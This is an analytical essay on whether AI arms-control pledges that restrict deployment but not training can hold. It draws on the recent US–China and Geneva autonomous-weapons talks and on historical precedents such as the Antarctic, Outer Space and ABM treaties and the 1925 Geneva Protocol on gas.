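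These proposals would fill a gap in the Shenzhen understanding, since it's unclear whether an attack on a computer network counts as a "major military action". They leave both countries free to build the cyber weapons and train the models that operate them. But the confusion that makes Sisson's rule desirable also makes it hard to enforce. A government could blame a malfunction whether it let its AI attack without permission or ordered the attack, and the victim would have little evidence to disprove that claim.

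Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Agreeing on one may take time. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams needed two parallel lists of terms, one by each country's experts, just to understand each other. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found no glossary that both sides had accepted, and noted that Chinese experts had begun to spell out what meaningful human control involves, while their American counterparts did not use the term. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons instead called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying how much judgement is appropriate.

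Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to handle them, because its foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms-control department. In the United States, the subject is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. China has reservations, however, and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

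### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

While the presidents were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were trying to write rules for many more countries. Their meeting, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. The convention is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its full title refers to "prohibitions or restrictions on the use" of weapons, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others.

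Delegates had discussed lethal autonomous weapons there for more than a decade. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once somebody has activated them, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and a drone whose pilot chooses every target remotely does not count as autonomous. Depending on its settings, the same drone might wait for approval before attacking or attack without it, so a ban on autonomous weapons may work largely as a ban on one way of using a weapon.

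The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so the result could be a binding protocol or something much weaker. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expected the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

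Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most countries supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, which would have implied that a treaty was the goal, and the conference settled on "develop".

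The disagreement is partly about whether existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. In earlier rounds, the United States and Russia argued that this law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that a commander can't reliably obey these rules with a weapon whose effects nobody can predict or limit. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict both the development and use of the rest. This would go further than a ban on use, but it would not limit the training of general-purpose models.

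Military interest surely plays a part as well. Less than two months before the conference, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. China has sought a middle position. In 2018 its delegation to the talks said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

Most states support binding rules. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution with a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. But such resolutions are only recommendations, and the Convention's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate to negotiate. The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the land-mine treaty did in the 1990s. They would probably get a stronger text,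 but without some of the states most likely to deploy the weapons.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remains possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had stopped the conference from reviewing how members carry out the existing convention. That failure is a discouraging sign for adding software verification to the forum's work.

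### Cheap promises or a first step?

Governments arguably gave up little by making these pledges. Bessent came close to saying so when he insisted that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. A promise that a human will approve major operations does not limit this competition. It is also weak evidence of restraint, because most governments would want that approval anyway, since few leaders would choose to let a machine start a war.

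A more hopeful reading is that, because the pledges do not require either country to give up its lead, rivals can agree on them now and then build habits and institutions that make harder agreements possible. In 2024 the promise covered only nuclear weapons, and in 2026, under a different American president, it apparently extended to major military actions in general. The governments have also agreed on a channel for incidents and may compare how they test models, both of which a later limit on deployment would need.

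But the promise has become less precise as it has broadened. Biden and Xi published a sentence about one kind of decision, while the accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed are several paraphrases by a Treasury secretary and a Chinese version that does not match them. These promises also count as a first step only if a later step requires governments to give something up. An agreed definition of human control might force an army to change how it approves targets, and a threshold for incident reports would oblige a government to admit embarrassing failures. If the two countries accept obligations like these over the next year or two, the hopeful reading will be much more plausible. For now, the evidence from Washington and Beijing better fits the cynical reading. The Geneva mandate is harder to judge because its experts have only begun their work.

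On either reading, a government could secretly train a powerful model without breaking any of these commitments. The incident channel might give it a reason to disclose the model, but only after something had gone wrong, and it could still choose not to.

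## How did treaties fare that banned stationing weapons but not owning them?

Since 1959, nuclear-armed states have made a series of agreements to keep weapons out of a region, or a kind of weapon out of service, while remaining free to build and own almost anything elsewhere. As far as the public record shows, no party has broken one of these agreements by secretly preparing and then suddenly deploying the banned weapons. That is encouraging for proposals to restrict AI deployment but not training. However, several of the agreements held partly because heavy equipment is slow to move and hard to hide, whereas AI model weights can be moved quickly and hidden easily.

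### Antarctica and the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60 degrees south. It does not limit the weapons members keep at home, and soldiers may still go there to support scientific work. The treaty text, published by the United Nations, lets the main members appoint observers with "complete freedom of access at any time" to any part of the continent. Members have inspected one another's stations since the 1960s without finding a hidden base. A state that decided to break the treaty would be slow to deploy weapons, because it would have to bring them in by ship or aircraft, mostly during the short summer, and then supply a site that its rivals could enter at any time.

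Inspections are probably only part of the reason governments have kept weapons out of Antarctica. A missile there would be expensive, exposed and farther from most targets than one at home or in a submarine. With so little reason to put weapons there, governments had few military secrets to protect, which is why they accepted such open access.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 has much weaker verification. It bans nuclear weapons, launching installations and weapons stores on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. The treaty text in Archivio Disarmo's *Sea Bed Treaty* (1971) also bans other weapons of mass destruction there. Each party checks compliance by its own means, with help from others if needed, but few countries can search the deep ocean. A navy with suitable ships could perhaps place a few weapons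 there within months without being noticed.

No confirmed violation of the Seabed Treaty has come to light. But the treaty is poor evidence that a ban can work without inspectors, because the superpowers gave up an option that neither much wanted, while missile submarines remained legal. Submarines can carry the same warheads as a launcher on the seabed, and they can move. The Soviet Union had proposed demilitarising the seabed completely, but the United States refused because submarine systems were vital to its defence, according to the Arms Control Association.

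### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was modeled on the Antarctic Treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, forbids states to place "any objects carrying nuclear weapons" in orbit around the Earth. A state may still build nuclear warheads and rockets, keep them together at a launch site, and fire ballistic missiles that cross space on the way to a target.

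Nobody has a right to inspect the rocket before launch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts that President Eisenhower insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations when he first proposed the ban in 1960, while the Soviet Union routinely rejected intrusive inspections. The United States also had secrets to protect, because an inspector looking for bombs at an American launch site might have seen spy satellites. Washington eventually decided that it could track launches and satellites well enough to do without inspections. But tracking can't show whether an object contains a warhead. A state with a weapon and a rocket ready could violate the ban within hours.

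In November 1967, a few weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down on its target before it had completed one circuit of the Earth. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. McNamara said the missile did not violate the treaty, because it would not complete a full orbit and the tests had carried no nuclear warhead. Critics replied that an object at orbital speed and height is in orbit, even if it is brought down before completing a circuit.

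His reading let the Soviet Union develop the missile, fly it with dummy payloads and keep it ready in silos. Even on the critics' reading, a clear breach would have required launching a live warhead, and by then a nuclear war would probably have begun. The dispute faded because the missile added little to the hundreds of ordinary ones already aimed at the United States. The two countries explicitly agreed to ban such missiles in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, and the Soviet Union retired its 18 launchers by the early 1980s.

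Compliance with the Outer Space Treaty came into doubt again in February 2024, when the White House said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon whose deployment would violate the treaty. American officials described a satellite that would carry a nuclear device. They later linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite launched in 2022, but did not claim that it was armed. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban.

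The allegation remains unresolved. In June 2026, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* still referred to concerns about "possible" deployment, and proposed ways to add the verification that Article IV lacks. Even if the American account is correct, Russia has not yet broken Article IV, because developing the weapon is legal. Russia also has some reason not to launch the weapon. A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage satellites indiscriminately and could degrade whole orbital regions for long periods, endangering the satellites of Russia and its partners.

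### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range missiles, although both had good reasons to want such defences. Negotiators feared that if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to get through. Soviet work on defences in the 1960s had already helped persuade the United States to put several warheads on each missile.

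The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to research any technology and to defend two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States dismantled its own, which cost more to run than its limited protection was worth.

The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wanted to ensure that building a nationwide defence would take several years of observable work. Large radars took longest to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. It also capped the number of launchers at test ranges. The parties could not give other states technical descriptions or blueprints of the prohibited systems,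 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. An AI agreement would have even greater need of a ban on such transfers, because a copy of a model's weights is both the blueprint and the finished product.

In Article V, the strictest part of the ABM Treaty, each party undertook not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. Fixed interceptors could protect only the area around the permitted site, but a country with a stock of mobile launchers could spread them quickly over its territory, and weapons in orbit would cover all of it from the start. A ban on deployment alone would have come too late, because a country that had produced these weapons could soon have a nationwide defence, so the negotiators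 also banned development and testing.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the development of space-based missile defenses, but not research on them. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that "development" began when a prototype, or a rough working model, left the laboratory for field testing. An important reason, he said, was that laboratory work was difficult to observe by satellite. Under this rule, engineers could design a space-based laser, build it and fire it indoors, but they would break the treaty if they put it into orbit and tested it against a missile.

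The United States also had a motive besides observability. It had a secret programme on fixed, land-based lasers, and President Nixon instructed his negotiators to protect its testing. The treaty allowed both countries to test new types of fixed defences at agreed ranges, but not to deploy them. The boundary at field testing was also less firm than Smith's explanation suggests. Soviet negotiators accepted it only implicitly, and the two sides never wrote down an agreed definition.

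That omission caused trouble in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union tried to ban research on space weapons. According to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, Soviet negotiators described the work they wanted to ban inconsistently, partly because they were applying terms from their own weapons programme to an American programme with different stages. American and Chinese AI developers might easily have the same problem with the terms "testing" and "internal use".

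A Soviet laser site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, shows how little outsiders could learn about laboratory work. The Pentagon believed that a laser there could attack satellites, having seen a large device for aiming the beam and knowing that the building used about five megawatts of electricity. When the Soviets let American visitors inside in 1989, they found lasers hundreds of times too weak for missile defence. Intelligence agencies had found the right building but misjudged what was in it, a likely mistake with data centres too.

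### The dispute over new technologies

President Reagan called for a nationwide missile shield in 1983, and his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began to study lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. The usual reading of Article V allowed much of this research but not tests of full-scale weapons in space. In October 1985 the administration announced a broader reading that would allow such tests for technologies that had not existed in 1972.

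Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based the broad reading on two passages. Article II defined a missile-defence system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated this list as complete and concluded that Article V's ban did not apply to lasers. He also cited Agreed Statement D, a supplement to the treaty, which required the parties to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". He argued that if the parties expected such systems to be created, they must have meant to permit development and testing.

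The senior American negotiators, except Paul Nitze, rejected Sofaer's reading. They had inserted the word "currently" to show that the list was only an example. In 1971 the American delegate Sidney Graybeal had asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether Article V would cover "any type of present or future components", and Karpov had agreed. Agreed Statement D also made sense without Sofaer's reading, since the treaty let the parties create new systems at fixed sites on land. The Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate when asking it to approve the treaty.

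The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, argued that important SDI projects needed long advance planning that could start only once the government had adopted that reading. But it acknowledged that the administration had run a "vigorous research program" under the narrow reading. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who studied the classified test plans, concluded that researchers could address all the scientific questions identified by then within the treaty's traditional limits.

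The treaty's text and history strongly favour the narrow reading. The Reagan administration never carried out tests under the broad reading, Congress refused to pay for them from 1987, and President Clinton formally abandoned that reading in 1993. If it had prevailed, either country could have tested a space-based defence until only deployment remained. An AI treaty that defined the systems it covers by today's model designs would invite a similar argument.

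The narrow reading of the ABM Treaty did not prevent large preparations either. By 1990 the United States had spent about $20 billion on SDI, openly aiming to build a defence that the treaty prohibited. Most of this work was legal because the treaty restricted field tests and deployment, not the intention to abandon its limits later.

### A violation and a lawful exit

The clearest violation was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, which American intelligence discovered in 1983. It stood about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not agree to dismantle it until 1989. The Soviet foreign minister then admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

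The Soviet Union probably chose the radar's location to save money. The radar filled a gap in early-warning coverage that would otherwise have needed one or two stations in remote north-eastern Siberia, and it was poorly suited to guiding interceptors. The United States could not have known this in 1983. It had time to argue about the radar for six years because the site was never more than an empty shell, years from operation.

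The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended through legal withdrawal rather than cheating. President George W. Bush wanted to build defences against smaller missile powers, so he gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Crews in Alaska lowered the new system's first interceptor into its silo in July 2004, 31 months after the notice. Even a rich country with decades of research behind it could not deploy the defences quickly after choosing to leave legally.

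Supporters of the withdrawal point out that the predicted disaster did not follow. The Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* says "the sky most definitely did not fall." Russia did renounce the START II treaty on offensive weapons the day after the withdrawal, and in 2018 President Putin presented new missiles designed to evade American defences, though it is difficult to say how many of these Russia would have built anyway. For an agreement on AI, the withdrawal clause may matter more than whether this withdrawal did harm. Under a similar clause, a state that had lawfully trained and tested a model could give six months' notice and deploy the model the day the notice expired.

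### Tanks behind the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks there and had to destroy or convert the excess. The treaty did not limit how many of these weapons the Soviet Union could own east of the Urals. Unlike the ABM Treaty, it provided for inspectors on the ground, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

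The Soviet Union was free to move weapons out of the treaty area, and it had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out before the treaty was signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*. That was more than the two alliances together had to eliminate, which was about 47,600 pieces at signature. The number of Soviet sites open to inspection also fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000 because many units no longer held any of the listed weapons, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

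Some of these moves took place because Soviet forces were already leaving eastern Europe, under unilateral promises and agreements with the host countries. But a congressional report in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* found that the Soviet defence establishment had also wanted to avoid destroying equipment as the treaty required. The army had reassigned other tanks and guns to coastal defence and naval infantry units, which Moscow claimed the treaty did not cover. NATO governments worried that trains could quickly bring the equipment moved east back across the Urals, and they held up ratification.

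In June 1991 the Soviet Union made a legally binding promise to count the weapons in its naval and coastal units, and a political promise to eliminate at least 14,500 of its weapons east of the Urals. Inspectors could watch the destruction in Europe, but NATO could monitor it east of the Urals only by satellite. According to another chapter of the Federation of American Scientists' history, Russia later moved the deadline for the eastern weapons to 2000 and invited experts to examine equipment before scrapping it. Pressure on the Soviet Union worked fairly well, but it depended on the Soviet government being weak and wanting the treaty.

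The CFE Treaty lasted beyond the confrontation it was meant to stabilise, but broke down when hostility returned. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and formally withdrew in 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023). When Russia massed troops around Ukraine in 2021, CFE inspectors had not had access to Russian units for more than a decade.

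Governments relied on even less verification when they withdrew tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. None of these promises was legally binding or came with inspections. Bush said the United States would keep some of the withdrawn weapons in central storage, available for a future crisis.

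Washington and Moscow withdrew and destroyed thousands of warheads. They acted quickly because both feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises. Russia disagreed, and without inspections neither side could prove its case. In 2023 President Putin announced that Russia had begun to station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus.

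The breakout times below are rough judgements. Except for the ABM Treaty, they assume that the state already owns the weapons.

| Agreement | What it banned | What stayed legal | Breakout time | Who could look | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica | Weapons elsewhere; soldiers supporting science | Months | Observers from the main members, anywhere | Still in force; no hidden base found |
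| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Building them; missiles that cross space | Hours, once a rocket is ready | Each state, by tracking satellites | Still in force; US allegation of 2024 unresolved |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons fixed to the deep seabed | Missile submarines | Weeks to months | Each state, by its own means | Still in force; no confirmed violation |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Nationwide missile defence; field tests of mobile types | Research; one defended site | Years | Each side, mainly by satellite | One clear violation; US withdrew in 2002 |
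| CFE Treaty (1990) | Heavy weapons in Europe above a ceiling | Any number east of the Urals | Weeks to months | Inspectors in Europe; satellites beyond | Large reductions; Russia suspended in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| Tactical nuclear withdrawals (1991–92) | Listed weapons at sea or with ground forces (by promise only) | Some weapons in storage | Days to weeks | No inspectors | Large withdrawals; Russian compliance disputed |

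### Why the agreements held

A cynical explanation is that governments gave up only places where they did not want weapons. This explains Antarctica and the seabed very well, and orbit fairly well, because a warhead on a satellite passes over its target only at certain times, while a missile on the ground can be fired at any moment. It does not explain why the Soviet Union accepted deep cuts in Europe, where a war between the alliances would have been fought. But the tanks there were losing military value as the Warsaw Pact dissolved, and Russia left the treaty once it again saw value in being free of limits.

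The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons resembles the Antarctic Treaty. It should last, but its survival will prove little about harder cases. A limit on the capability of deployed models resembles Europe in the 1980s, because almost every ministry and company would find a more capable model useful. Governments would notice daily what the limit made them give up, and they would be giving up more as their unused models improved.

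Slow and visible breakout is the best explanation for the ABM Treaty's thirty years. It was not essential everywhere, because the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has survived even though a prepared state could break out in hours. But where the forbidden weapon was valuable, negotiators worked hard to lengthen the warning time. Software takes most of this protection away. Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, and its owner stores each as one byte. The file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and a fast network link carries 10¹¹ bits a second, so the time needed to copy the file to another data centre is:

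8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹¹ = 80 seconds

Loading the weights onto chips and checking that the model runs might take minutes or hours. The number of chips still limits how many copies can run at once, but a state with a large commercial AI industry already has plenty.

A model in a data centre needs more work before it is a useful weapon, which restores some of the delay. To put a model in charge of air defences, an army needs software that connects it to radars and launchers, officers who know how to use it, and exercises to find out where it fails. This could take months or years, and parts of it happen outdoors. But the army could finish most of the work legally with a weaker model, or with one that only advises, and then replace the weights. Even this delay mostly disappears for cyberattacks, which need no launcher.

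Article V banned the earliest step that a rival could observe, because its drafters saw that mobile defences could spread quickly once built. An AI agreement could do the same. For a military AI system, that step might be an exercise in which a model controls real launchers. The ban would include exercises with dummy warheads, which a ban on attacks alone would permit. The parties would lose some useful safety testing, but each would gain some warning.

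The same reasoning, which favours restricting the earliest observable step, is a problem for anyone who wants to leave training unrestricted. In missile defence, hidden laboratory work came before the conspicuous work. For a large general-purpose model the order is nearly reversed, since training is easier to observe than inference, so a drafter would often choose to restrict the training run. Without a limit on training, most of the warning would have to come from inspecting models in service.

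States also had little to gain from cheating, because their rivals kept large forces. A few bombs in orbit or on the seabed would not have protected either superpower from thousands of warheads on missiles and submarines. Missile defence might have threatened that balance, so the United States prepared decoys and other countermeasures. In 1987 a Pentagon official, Lawrence Woodruff, testified that a small number of American missiles with these countermeasures could overcome the defences around Moscow. The United States could tolerate some doubt about Soviet compliance because it could already counter a violation.

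This explanation applies to AI better than slow breakout does, at least between countries with similar models. If each has a strong model that it may legally train and study, a government that deploys a forbidden one has an advantage only until its rival does the same. That protection depends on the rival keeping its model, which a restriction on use allows and a ban on possession would not. But nuclear retaliation did not require equal arsenals, since a smaller one could still destroy cities. A somewhat weaker cyber model may be unable to stop a stronger one, or to recover what the stronger one has stolen or damaged in its first hours. Countries without advanced models could not respond in kind and would have to rely on an ally or on other weapons.

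## Did bans on use stop states from developing the weapons?

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany kept their promise not to use poison gas against each other in battle, while their factories made thousands of tons of it. A ban on use can therefore hold without slowing development, so whether states obey a ban and whether it slows development need separate evidence. There is little evidence on either, and the most useful examples are four treaties, on gas, submarine attacks, hostile changes to the environment, and blinding lasers. Unlike the stationing treaties, these let a state deploy the weapon almost anywhere, and a state violated them only if it attacked with the weapon.

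### Why the Geneva Protocol left stockpiles legal

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare". The League of Nations had already debated whether such a ban made sense without a ban on production (Zanders, 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). In 1920 the League's military advisers said that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought that preventing the use of gas required preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, wanted scientists to publish all their work on war gases, hoping that shared knowledge would make the weapons impractical. The Protocol's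 drafters settled for a ban on use.

The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which made the Protocol a contract among them. If one party used gas, its victim could lawfully reply with gas, and no party owed anything to a country that had not joined. France stated this in a reservation when it ratified in 1926, and the Soviet Union and Britain made similar reservations. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, these reservations and the contractual wording turned the Protocol into an agreement not to use gas first. The Protocol had no system of verification.

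A state that reserves the right to retaliate with a banned weapon needs to have that weapon. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that planners could regard a stockpile both as a way to enforce the treaty and as insurance. Signs of preparation in one country then strengthened the case for preparing in others. In 1937, the German specialist Rudolf Hanslian listed 30 countries whose armed forces had a chemical warfare organisation.

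The ban may even have encouraged Japan's germ weapons programme. SIPRI reports that Japan apparently began to study these weapons partly because European powers had given them so much attention at Geneva. The Japanese army started experiments in 1935 and had a research staff of 3,000 within five years.

### How Germany developed nerve agents in secret

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 had put Germany under a stricter rule than a ban on use, forbidding it to possess, manufacture or import chemical weapons. *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017) reports that the army evaded the ban by scattering small research groups across Germany and abroad and by working secretly with the Soviet Red Army. After the Nazis took power in 1933, research grew until three army centres employed more than 1,000 people. Versailles may have kept the work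 small before then, though a government preparing for war would probably have expanded it under any treaty. Hitler renounced the Versailles limits on German arms in 1935, which left only the ban on use.

The first nerve agent, tabun, came out of civilian research. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, made it in December 1936 while looking for better insecticides. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles, and victims die because they can no longer breathe. Companies had to report inventions of military value, so IG Farben told the army, and Schrader demonstrated tabun in Berlin in 1937. According to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*, army researchers found it so potent that they called it taboo, which gave it its name. In 1938 Schrader's group found sarin, which is deadlier.

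Construction of a tabun factory began in 1940 at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau. From 1942, workers there made the agent and filled shells with it. According to Schmaltz, the operators forced concentration camp prisoners to do this work with too little protection. Accidents were frequent, even among the German workers, and some were fatal. By early 1945 the factory had made about 12,000 tons of tabun. From the autumn of 1944, the army and the companies systematically destroyed their records and gave the orders to do so only by word of mouth.

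The Allies missed a chance to learn about Germany's nerve agents in 1943. That May, British troops in Tunisia captured a German chemist who described a nearly odourless new agent that attacked the nerves. British intelligence wrote up his account in July, but the government's chemical weapons experts doubted it. Allied soldiers found unfamiliar shells in April 1945, and British chemists then identified their contents. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) says the Allies had no knowledge of these weapons. That is a fair description of what Allied commanders understood, but interrogators had heard about the new agent from the captured chemist.

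Germany developed a new class of weapon and, from 1942, produced it on an industrial scale without violating the Geneva Protocol, and its enemies did not understand what it had.

### Why Germany did not use them

Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for Germany's restraint. In May 1942 Churchill publicly promised to answer any gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on Germany, and the following February he wrote privately of "drenching the German cities with gas", as quoted in *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*. Allied bombers could reach those cities, and the German air force could not reply on the same scale. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later testified that this was why he had tried to persuade Hitler that starting a gas war would be folly. Hermann Göring said at Nuremberg that retaliation would have crippled an army that relied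 on horses for its supplies, according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*. Mustard gas would have been enough for such retaliation, so the Allies did not need nerve agents of their own.

Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for why Germany didn't use the new agents in the last months of the war, when its cities were already in ruins and its leaders had less to protect. By the autumn of 1944 three senior Nazis, Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, wanted to use them whatever the consequences, and Goebbels demanded their use again after the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Speer recalled that Hitler once hinted at gassing the advancing Soviet troops but dropped the subject when no one at the meeting agreed.

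A related explanation is that Hitler wrongly believed the Allies could make nerve agents too. The main evidence is the testimony of Otto Ambros, an IG Farben executive, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*. He described a meeting on 15 May 1943 at which Hitler said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that he had good reason to think other countries knew of tabun, because it had appeared in print as early as 1902 and sarin was patented. He added in testimony hosted by PHDN that if Germany used these agents, other countries would soon be able to make much more of them. He did not claim that the Allies already had stocks.

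Ambros gave this account at his own trial, where appearing to be a restraining influence helped him. Another passage in the trial record does credit him with helping to dissuade Hitler from using gas. But Ambros also testified that Hitler had not wanted to use it, so Hitler may not have needed much dissuading.

Germany was also unready for much of the war. At the same meeting, Ambros reported that the army had less than half of what the General Staff wanted for most types of gas. Legro (2000) explains in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of the newest agents were not yet usable by troops in 1939, and that early victories made them seem unnecessary. Gas was also poorly suited to the German style of attack, because it would have contaminated ground that German infantry was about to cross.

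By June 1944 this had changed. Germany had large stocks of nerve agents and was defending beaches against crowded landing forces, an almost ideal target for gas. The American general Omar Bradley wrote that even a light sprinkling of a long-lasting gas could have made his troops lose their foothold on Omaha Beach. SIPRI mentions reports that the Germans issued and then withdrew orders to use gas there.

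Moral revulsion is not a convincing explanation for Nazi Germany's decision not to use gas in battle, because the regime murdered millions of people, many of them with gas. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence for some writers' suggestion that Hitler was reluctant because he had been gassed in the First World War. SIPRI found some evidence that Britain would have used gas first, against German troops on English beaches, if Hitler had invaded in 1940.

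The norm against gas may have worked more slowly, by discouraging preparation. SIPRI argues that early in the Second World War, states were restrained largely by a shortage of chemical weapons and a general reluctance to acquire them. They were reluctant partly because a large programme was politically awkward for a government that had condemned gas. If so, the Protocol reduced development somewhat before 1939, although most officers doubted the value of gas anyway, and the effect had worn off by about 1941.

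Each explanation fits some years better than others. Unreadiness and fast advances probably mattered most at first, and the threat of retaliation mattered more once the Allies controlled the air. In the final months, much seems to have depended on generals and officials who wouldn't support using the weapons. The Protocol gave both sides a shared rule, which they promised each other to respect when war began, but they kept to it mostly for these other reasons.

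### Opponents who could not reply

Governments were less restrained against weaker enemies. Italy ratified the Protocol without reservation in 1928, but in 1935–36 it used gas on a large scale against Ethiopia, which had no gas to retaliate with. The ban applied between the two countries because Ethiopia had joined the Protocol a month before the first reports of these attacks.

Japan offers a better test because the same army faced two kinds of opponent. It routinely used gas in China, apparently without needing approval from the top, and China could do little in return. But when the Army General Staff asked to use gas against American forces in the Marianas in 1944, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo refused. The treaty cannot explain the difference, because neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the Protocol. Japan probably held back because the United States had the bombers and gas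 factories to retaliate.

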